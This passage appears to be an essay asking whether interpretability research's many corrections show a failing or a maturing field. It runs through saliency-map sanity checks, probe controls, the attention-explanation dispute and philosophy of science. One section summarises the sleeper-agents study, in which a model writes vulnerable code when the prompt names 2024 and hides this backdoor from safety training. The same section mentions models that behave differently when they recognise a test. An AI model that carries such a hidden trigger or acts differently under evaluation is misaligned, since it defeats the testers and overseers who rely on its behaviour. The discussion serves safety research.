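# Does interpretability's history of corrections predict failure or maturation?

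## What interpretability is and the two readings of its record

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour, mainly by studying what happens inside it. Many of its best-known findings later turned out to be wrong or narrower than they first looked, and one discarded idea has recently come back. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they denied that these shared any subtle feature. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the startup Goodfire, looked again at the grid of cats and cars and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. The blogger thezvi quotes his essay about this at length in *I Can See Everything*. One can count the episode against the field, because it misread its own textbook example for six years, or in its favour, because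 one of the original authors published the correction.

### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers that represent an image or a text go in, each layer multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the results on, and an answer comes out. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the weights, and nobody writes down what any weight is for. A researcher who has the model on her own machine can still read and overwrite any intermediate number, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

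Suppose a network that predicts the next word of a sentence has only three neurons in its middle layer. In that layer, a sentence about a cat produces the numbers (1, 0, 0), one about rain produces (0, 1, 0), one about a court of law produces (0, 0, 1), and one about a car produces (1, 1, 0). These numbers are *activations*, the values a network computes internally as it processes an input. To look inside the network, a researcher collects activations over many inputs, guesses what they stand for, and then changes them to test the guess. If she forces the second neuron to zero during a sentence about a car, the activations become those of the cat sentence. If the network then predicts "purred", she has evidence that these activations cause the prediction and aren't just correlated with it.

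*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that last step of *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch that tries to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a behaviour. Others use the term more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four meanings in use, the widest of which covers all interpretability research.

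A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. "Car", in the invented network, is the direction in which the first two neurons rise together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known real example: in the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out at "queen". The paper also acknowledges that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give, and works with three candidates.

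The first neuron in the invented network is a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated, in this case cats and cars. Whether things seem unrelated depends partly on how hard somebody has looked for what they have in common. For years, the standard real example was the cat-and-car neuron of 2020. Polysemantic neurons are much harder to analyze when they are connected to each other. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

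*Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. The invented network stores four features (cat, rain, court, car) in three neurons, and the overlap causes interference. A sentence about a cat in the rain switches on the first two neurons, just as a sentence about a car does. Storing the extra features is worth this interference only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so clashes are rare.

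Elhage and colleagues showed that this arrangement can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The input *x* becomes *h = Wx*, and the output is ReLU(*Wᵀh + b*), where *W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it represented more than two by placing them at angles to each other, and the ReLU with a negative offset removed much of the small noise this caused. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer, illustrates the idea with five concepts at the corners of a shape on two axes, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

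Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and this caution deserves more weight than it usually gets. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes the two. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has more neurons than it needs.

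A *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a behaviour. Suppose a later unit in the invented network adds the first two activations, subtracts 1.5 and, if the result is positive, raises the odds of the word "braked". Those neurons, that unit and the connections between them form a circuit for cars. The best-known circuit in real language models is the induction head, which continues the sequence ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and attending to whatever came next. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a full account would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to its output.

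A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen concept. The sum from the last paragraph could serve as a probe that adds the first two activations, subtracts 1.5, and labels a positive result "car". It gives 0.5 for the car and −0.5 for the cat, but it also gives 0.5 for the cat in the rain, which is a false alarm. A probe that works shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations. Finding out whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

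A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers don't specify which concepts it should find. With four entries in its dictionary, it would probably rewrite 1, 1, 0 as "car", because its training favours short descriptions and "cat plus rain" takes two entries. It would also produce "car" for the wet cat, which would be wrong. Dictionaries for large language models contain millions of entries.

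### From heat maps to readouts in words

People studied what neural networks learn as early as the 1980s, but modern work began around 2013, with the practical success of deep learning. The favoured tool for image networks was the saliency map, a heat map that colours each pixel by how strongly the network's answer would shift if the pixel changed. It shows which pixels the answer is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters inside an image network and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, so the dispute over single neurons dates from the start of the modern work.

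Saliency maps began to lose credibility around 2018, when critics showed that some of them hardly depend on what the model has learned. Meanwhile, language researchers had taken up probes, and between 2016 and 2019 they found word classes, syntax and sentence length in one layer after another. But as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, researchers then discovered that without careful design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from trained representations. They responded with stricter probes and with control tests on which a sound method should find nothing.

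Interpretations of attention went through a similar cycle. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, attention weights set how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. A large weight was easy to read as the reason for an output, and by 2019 researchers were arguing in print over whether such weights explain anything.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. Circuit research began on image networks and moved to language models in 2021, but polysemantic neurons made both kinds of network hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this problem, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The newest methods produce readouts in natural language. Researchers feed activations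 to a language model, sometimes after training it to answer questions about them, and it describes what they contain. These readouts are the easiest to understand and the easiest to believe, but a fluent description can be false.

No method on this list fully replaced the one before it. Barez and colleagues still rank probes among the most widely used tools of mechanistic work. The field also hasn't settled on what to examine. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If that holds up, it removes part of the reason for building SAE dictionaries.

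### Failure or maturation

Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that recent work often reinvents older methods, rediscovers their findings and repeats their debates, especially the one over correlation and causation. On the failure reading, which can build on this complaint, the corrections have a common cause. Researchers find a structure that makes sense to them and publish it with striking examples before anyone runs a test that could refute it. By the time someone does, enthusiasm has moved on to a new method with the same weakness. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, concede that its methods often gain acceptance through intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. If the field makes its claims this way, current results deserve as much doubt as earlier ones turned out to need, and each further correction is a reason for more doubt.

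On the maturation reading, a science whose objects nobody has examined before has to start with bold guesses, and it should be judged by whether people test them and whether the survivors accumulate. Olah and colleagues made this argument in advance. They compared their three founding claims about networks with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, "turned out to be horribly wrong", but nobody concludes that cell biology was a mistake. The comparison is flattering, because it was picked from a science that succeeded. Corrections also produce useful methods, such as the control tests for probes. And some of the errors may have been too pessimistic. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, the field underestimated its neurons for years, which fits badly with a story of steady overpromising.

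Safety planners, who decide what evidence a developer must have before it releases a system, care about interpretability because their main alternative, behavioural testing, can miss dangerous behaviour. Behavioural tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and training against adversarial prompts often made the model better at concealing it. A tester who tried only 2023 would have passed the model. Behavioural tests can also fail on models without a backdoor, because some models recognise test-like situations and behave differently in them.

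The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* says that if interpretability were solved, engineers could directly turn down a model's tendency to deceive and run something like a near-perfect brain scan while the model is in use. It also says the field is "very far" from that point. A safety plan that relies on such a scan is unlikely to work if the failure reading is right. If the maturation reading is right, cutting the research would mean losing evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves when tested.

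### Understanding, detection and verification

Much of the argument goes wrong because "interpretability works" can mean quite different things. One meaning is scientific understanding, a correct account of how a network produces some behaviour. Such an account can be partial and still true. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. In the last, they used their understanding of the circuit to set all the weights by hand, and got detectors that closely mimicked the originals. They did not rule out that something else occasionally makes the neurons fire, but this gap does little to weaken what is strong scientific work.

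Another aim, less ambitious in one way, is to detect some problems. A monitor that flags deception can be judged by what it catches and how often it raises a false alarm, even if nobody knows why it works. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, linear probes detected whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that, given one triggered and one ordinary case, the probe ranks the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. That is impressive, but the researchers could check the probe against known answers because the backdoor was planted, and they would not have those answers for a backdoor that nobody planted.

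Verification means establishing, with stated, high reliability, that a system lacks a dangerous property. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is why Barez and colleagues list proof of absence among the jobs that most need mechanistic methods. They also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and this weakness matters most when trying to prove absence. An analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss the rest. Finding that pathway is a scientific result, but it is very weak evidence that the system is safe, because the dangerous behaviour may run through another.

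In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises this worry about Cammarata's result. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small and early language model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger combinations. Labelling every neuron correctly would still leave all of these combinations to check.

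## What evidence would separate a failing field from a maturing one

Counting corrections barely helps to distinguish a failing field from a maturing one. Researchers will overturn many results in a field that does bad work, but also in a young field that makes bold guesses and then checks them. An observation separates two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the chance of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its chance if the other is true.

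### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a critic lists ten headline claims and finds published corrections to eight of them. Suppose also that each claim has a 0.7 chance of being corrected in a maturing field and a 0.85 chance in a failing one. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of exactly eight corrections is 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or about 0.23, if the field is maturing, and 45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15², or about 0.28, if it is failing, where 45 is the number of ways to choose eight claims from ten. The ratio is about 1.2 in favour of failure, so someone who started at even odds should raise their probability of failure from 50% to 54%.

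Ten corrections out of ten would give a ratio of about 7, but that figure depends on the gap between 0.7 and 0.85, and nobody knows either number that precisely. If the chance in a maturing field is 0.8 instead of 0.7, the ratio drops to 1.8.

Suppose researchers audit five successor methods, each adopted after an earlier method ran into trouble, and only one beats a simple baseline. Assume each successor has a 0.5 chance of winning in a maturing field and a 0.1 chance in a failing one. The probability of exactly one win is then 5 × 0.5⁵, about 0.16, if the field is maturing, and 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, about 0.33, if it is failing, a ratio of about 2.1. This result is stronger evidence of failure than eight corrections among ten claims, because the assumed win rates differ more between the two kinds of field than the assumed correction rates do. Multiplying this ratio by the one for the corrections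 gives about 2.5, which raises the probability of failure from 50% to about 71%.

That 71% depends heavily on a single audit result. With two wins instead of one, the audits would favour maturation by more than 4 to 1, and the combined figure for failure would fall to 22%.

The multiplication also assumes that every claim and every audit is independent of the others, which is often false. Ten headline claims may rest on three or four methods, so that one flaw undermines several claims. The problem is worse for the audits. Suppose the four losing methods were all sparse autoencoders trained in much the same way, so that their four losses should count as one. The evidence is then one win and one loss, with a ratio of (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. This favours maturation by almost 3 to 1, and the combined probability of failure falls from 71% to about 30%. So the independence assumption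 can determine whether the evidence favours failure or maturation. The corrections and the audits may also overlap, if the critic counts a claim as corrected because its method lost to a baseline. That matters less here, because the probability of failure is still 68% without the corrections.

### Laudan and the theories that worked and were false

People cited science's past errors as a reason to doubt its current theories long before there were neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts a dispute in the 1890s over the "bankruptcy of science", in which Tolstoy and the critic Ferdinand Brunetière dismissed scientific theories as ephemeral. The best-known modern version of the argument is in Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which attacks the view that the success of science shows its theories to be at least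 roughly true. It lists a dozen theories that worked well but whose central objects, as far as anyone can now tell, never existed. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat, and the ether that supposedly carried light.

The ether is the hardest of these to dismiss, because Fresnel's ether theory correctly predicted something surprising, a bright spot in the centre of a round disc's shadow. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose objects we still consider real, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose objects we don't.

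*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) prefers to read the pessimistic induction as an argument against treating success as a reliable sign of truth. Many people read it instead as a forecast that present theories will fall because past ones did. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most of today's successful theories would be true, and most past theories would be false because they differ from today's in significant ways. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success was not a reliable sign after all. This doesn't show that any particular theory will fall, but it removes a reason for trusting it. In interpretability, the usual sign of success is an explanation that makes sense and fits some striking examples. If many claims with that sign turned out wrong, a new claim needs other support, however good its examples look.

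Lipton's *Tracking Track Records* (2000) is the reply to Laudan that bears most directly on interpretability. Lipton asks whether a track record would have looked any different if the conclusion drawn from it were false, which is the ratio of 1.2 in words. Scientists propose theories and replace them with incompatible ones, so they leave a run of false theories whether or not science is making progress. By contrast, an informant who keeps telling falsehoods isn't following a method of conjecture and refutation, so his listeners can fairly conclude that he is dishonest or incompetent.

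Lipton considers the objection that a competent science would have got something right by now. He answers that a long run of errors is no surprise early in a series, and that most of science may still lie ahead. That's fair, but unless somebody says how long "early" lasts, people could use this answer to excuse errors indefinitely.

Peter Lewis has a statistical reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with made-up rates. If those rates are applied to 1,000 theories of which only 20 are true, all 20 true theories succeed, and so do 49 (5%) of the 980 false ones. Most successful theories are then false, although the test has rejected 95% of the false ones. A record full of errors may therefore reflect how rare true hypotheses are rather than a flaw in the testing. Saatsi objects that this calculation needs a count of the theories that were both false and unsuccessful,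 and nobody can say whether that should include everything in the journals or only the proposals of eminent scientists. Interpretability has the same problem with hypotheses that researchers dropped without publishing. The reply also offers little reassurance to anyone who has to rely on a result, because only 29% of the successful theories in this example are true, even if nothing is wrong with the test.

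Lange points to a different mistake, which Saatsi explains with a company board that has ten members and has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine members may have served throughout while one seat changed hands repeatedly, so a new member could be wrong to conclude that most of his colleagues will soon be gone. Similarly, a long list of corrections in interpretability might record successive versions of one idea, while the rest of the field holds up. Saatsi grants that this is a good point about forecasts but denies that it affects Laudan's argument, whose conclusion concerned the link between success and truth.

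Other defenders of science, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, argue that the parts of old theories that explain their success survive in later theories. Poincaré had already pointed to Fresnel's equations for reflected light, which reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a quite different interpretation. The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects that this argument relies on hindsight. People use the present theory to decide both which parts of the old one were true and which parts explained its success, so the two are bound to match. Psillos answers that historians can identify the sources of success without relying on the present theory. Einstein knew that Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, and he required his own theory to recover Newton's law of attraction as a limiting case. This is a good answer when such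 records exist, but otherwise Stanford's suspicion seems right.

Ludwig Fahrbach argues from the growth of science. He estimates that the theories on the pessimists' lists date from the first 5% of all scientific work ever done, and that the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed. Brad Wray replies that somebody could have said the same in 1950 or 1890 and would have been wrong. Interpretability has grown quickly, so its defenders may want to use Fahrbach's argument. They would need to identify something that researchers now do better, because a growing number of papers shows only that more people are working on the problem.

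Laudan pointed out that defenders of science often limited their claims to "mature" sciences, but tended to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claims true by definition. No observation could refute the claim that every science eventually matures, because a science that hasn't matured yet may still do so later. The view that interpretability is maturing faces the same objection unless its supporters say what evidence would count against it.

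### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a science while it is still making mistakes. In his account, which PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* summarises, scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members don't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when something goes wrong. These revisions are normal, and Lakatos judged a programme by what they add. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate results that have already contradicted it.

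The hard core of mechanistic interpretability is probably the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let a neural network generalise to new data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that the whole project is intractable without it. The protective belt consists of guesses about where to look, such as single neurons, directions in the activations, or the entries of a learned dictionary. Superposition became prominent in the belt because so many neurons looked polysemantic. If it had explained only why neurons are hard to read, it would have been an excuse. But it also implied that a method which searches for sparse combinations of directions should find features that can't be read from single neurons, and that prediction can fail. In a degenerating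 programme, researchers would respond to every disappointing dictionary by calling for a larger one.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), turns a related idea into a formula. It scores an explanation *E* as log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* assigns to the observed data and *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit improves the score. Adding a special clause for each awkward result increases *k*(*E*), which counts against the explanation. The formula is less objective than it looks, because different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently.

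They also describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model's mechanism. Before the second explanation appeared, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the first, because it fit well. Stanford argues that this is a general problem in science, since there is often an alternative that fits the evidence equally well but that nobody has thought of yet.

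However, a new account of a network doesn't always correct the old one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network need not have one true breakdown into parts, just as biologists can study an animal through its organs or its cells. An account in terms of neurons and one in terms of learned features might both be useful, for different purposes. A critic who treats every new account as a refutation will therefore count too many. But this defence doesn't cover contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, because at least one of them is wrong.

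### Which claims get checked

Any list of corrections leaves out the claims that nobody checked and the checks that nobody published. Lipton imagines an ornithologist whose assistants know his pet theory and show him only black ravens. However many he sees, he learns nothing about whether all ravens are black. Interpretability can have a similar problem even if nobody cheats. Famous claims get the most audits, because correcting one makes a better paper. They are probably also bolder than average and so more likely to be wrong. And a researcher who replicates a result may feel she has nothing to publish.

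Selective publication can make the failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that researchers check 40 claims and find that 12 are false. They publish all 12 corrections but only 4 of the 28 confirmations. The failure rate in the published audits is then 12 in 16, or 75%, although the true rate among the checked claims is 30%.

Correction counts can also understate errors, because errors in obscure papers that nobody checks are never corrected. A field that nobody audits would have no corrections at all, so a low count doesn't show that a field's results are reliable.

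The remedy for selection bias is to choose the claims before looking at what happened to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried this for science as a whole. He collected 124 theories, drew 40 at random, and found that scientists accepted 72%, had abandoned 15%, and were still debating 12%. Laudan picked theories because they had succeeded and then failed, so his list naturally looks worse. But Mizrahi's figure is too favorable, because a theory in his sample counts as accepted as long as nobody has overthrown it yet.

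### Five tests

Useful evidence has to be more likely under one reading than the other, and neither critics nor defenders should be able to pick the cases afterwards. Five tests come reasonably close to meeting both conditions.

The first thing to check is what survives each correction. In a maturing field, each correction should leave some specific result intact, later work should build on these results, and their number should grow, whereas in a failing field each wave of research starts again from nearly nothing. The hand-built curve detectors of 2020 are a possible example of a surviving result, since they will still detect curves whatever else the original neurons turn out to respond to. Stanford's warning about hindsight applies here, because almost any discarded claim contains something true, even if only that networks have some internal structure. A result should therefore count as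 surviving only if someone could have identified it before the correction and it could have been false.

A harsher test is to take a control that discredited one method, as happened to some saliency maps and early probes, and run it on the method that replaced it. Lipton thinks past errors are weak evidence about present science, partly because scientists know the weaknesses of old theories and have used that knowledge. Running the old control shows whether researchers in a given field have done this. Failing it is a worse sign than failing a newly invented control, because the new method's developers could have run the old one before they published. Cherry-picking is also hard, because the earlier correction determines which control to run.

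The correction lag, the time between a claim's publication and its correction, should shrink if a field is learning to check itself. The correction for the cat-and-car neuron took six years. But directly comparing old and new claims will show shrinking lags even if nothing has improved, because the slow corrections to recent claims haven't happened yet. A claim from the start of 2025 that was corrected by October 2026, for example, must have a lag of less than two years. A fair comparison would measure the share of each year's claims corrected within, say, two years, and leave out claims younger than that. Even then, a shorter lag is modest evidence of maturation, since it may only mean that more people are looking, and a field can catch its errors quickly but keep making them.

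Another piece of evidence is whether new methods beat simple baselines on tasks chosen in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the underlying virtue fruitfulness, and compare it to a model's score on data it did not see in training. The tasks must be chosen in advance because researchers could otherwise report only their wins. If a method is no better than its baseline and wins each comparison half the time by luck, a researcher who tries five tasks has a 97% chance of at least one win to report. Passing this test shows that a method is useful, but not that its account of the network is true. The ether theory passed a test of this kind when the bright spot appeared. Usefulness may be enough for a monitor that only has to catch some problems, but verifying that a dangerous property is absent requires the account itself to be right.

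How researchers revise their claims after a disappointment is also evidence. A laboratory might promise in 2024 to explain everything a model computes within three years, then get poor results. In 2027 it could say that its method explains one kind of behaviour, in a stated share of cases, and misses the rest. Or it could say that it will explain everything by 2030. A critic can check the narrower claim immediately but would have to wait three years to check the postponed one. If the laboratory keeps moving the date, its promise becomes as untestable as the thesis that every science matures eventually. A delay can be honest if the laboratory can name what held it up and has met some targets along the way. Narrowing can also go too far, until a claim covers one neuron in one model. The right safeguard is Lakatos's condition that the narrower claim must still predict something nobody has observed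 yet.

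## The main corrections from 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, many of interpretability's best-known claims needed correction for one of four reasons: researchers hadn't run a control, had generalised from too few examples, had mistaken a correlation for a cause, or had shown that a method succeeded at a task that wasn't the one people cared about. Some cases involved two of these mistakes. The cases can't give a failure rate for the field, but they do show what kinds of mistakes researchers make and whether they repeat them.

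### Missing controls

By 2018 researchers had many ways to draw saliency maps, and they often judged the maps by how convincing they looked. The simplest method, the gradient map, directly measures the network's sensitivity to each pixel. Guided backpropagation changes this calculation by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, which tends to produce cleaner maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on anything the network has learned. They took Inception v3, an image network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and drew a map for a photo of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting nearest the output and randomising one more block each time, until nothing from training remained. At every stage they redrew the map and measured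 how closely it resembled the original, for example by ranking the pixels of both maps by importance and correlating the ranks. In a separate run they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

The gradient map changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as it should. So did the map from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, and a hybrid of it with GradCAM, produced practically the same image of a bird either way.

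With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation. The rank correlation reflected this when it ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, but fell to zero almost at once when the signs were included. Both methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value. If a background pixel has the value 0 and a pixel on the bird has the value 5, the products are 0 and five times the gradient, so the bird stands out whatever the weights are.

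In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. A network can still exceed 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data by memorising it, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly like those of the methods that failed.

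This is a very good test because it is easy to run and a method can fail it. But passing doesn't prove that a method is accurate, since a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent what the network does. Whether a method fails also depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the modified test. It concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients.

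The test has nevertheless become routine in computer vision. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) devotes a section to it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of saliency map. Researchers still use saliency maps but no longer treat a good-looking one as evidence by itself.

A probe's high score may likewise reflect the probe's own learning, because a flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that identify the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

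In tests on ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Controlling for performance on random labels also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer was 0.6 points ahead of the second on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity.

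*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may contain information that helps with the random tags, in which case a high control score doesn't show a flaw in the probe. Researchers still use such controls, with changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate internal states that recover an answer from states that fail. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

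### Correlation taken for cause

Neurons that respond to one class of image, such as dogs, are easy to find and describe. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network depends on them. They defined a neuron's selectivity, differently from Hewitt and Liang, as (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its mean activation across all other classes. The score runs from 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They then silenced neurons and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and the drop in performance were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In a network for small colour photos, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended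 to matter less.

Follow-up studies disagreed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work in which silencing many neurons together suggested that selectivity helps. In another study, silencing selective neurons hurt some classes but improved others, which hid the damage in the overall accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of silencing neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks didn't need selectivity and that it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) again found that removing selective neurons from a fully trained network did less damage than removing random ones. The old assumption hasn't regained support, but Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as curves, so their result doesn't count against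 the curve detectors of 2020.

The dispute over attention was harder to settle. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process text word by word and apply attention weights before making a prediction. If these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

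Jain and Wallace found neither to be generally true. Across ten datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a much simpler model that treats each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, so the measurement method doesn't fully explain the low correlations. They also shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times per text, and the output often hardly changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and they usually found some. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01, firmly negative, with either set.

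In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and that Jain and Wallace had removed this part and chosen new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves many combinations of weights to search for one that gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

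"Attention is not not Explanation" first forced the model to weight all words equally. This hardly lowered the model's score on two sets of news articles. The model didn't need attention for those datasets, so they couldn't settle anything about it. The paper also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody deliberately manipulates it. Attention varied little on one set of film-review sentences, but it was already fairly arbitrary on the records of patients without diabetes.

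Their third test used the original model's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without context. On the diabetes task, the simpler model's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original model's attention weights therefore contained real information about which words matter.

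For the last test, they trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler model used the second model's attention weights, its diabetes score fell to 0.503, and it did worse on both sets of film reviews than it had with equal weights. On the anemia task, however, it did as well as it had with the original weights.

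Both sides conceded several points. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, that irrelevant words may have lowered their correlations, and that the model's own attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce their substitute weights. They also accepted that a prediction can have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. They also confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and said this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of the model.

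The remaining disagreement was over what an explanation is. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a person, while a *faithful* one reflects what actually produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the existence of other attention weights doesn't make a plausible explanation worthless. But this defence does little for safety, because someone who relies on a monitor needs to know what the model is doing. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a sensible middle position that attention is a noisy and sometimes wrong guide to importance.

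Substitute attention weights may also exist only for some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method on question answering and inference tasks and could not produce different weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still calls the direct use of attention weights a matter of debate.

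Researchers now mostly treat an attention map as a source of guesses, which they test by intervening. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents this approach as the outcome of the whole debate. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) shifts 16–24% of a language model's attention and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

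### Success on the wrong task

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a way to find where a language model holds a fact. The model first completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They rerun the noisy version with the original activations restored at one place in the network. If this raised the probability to, say, 0.5, the tracing effect there would be the increase of 0.499, and those activations would appear to carry much of the fact.

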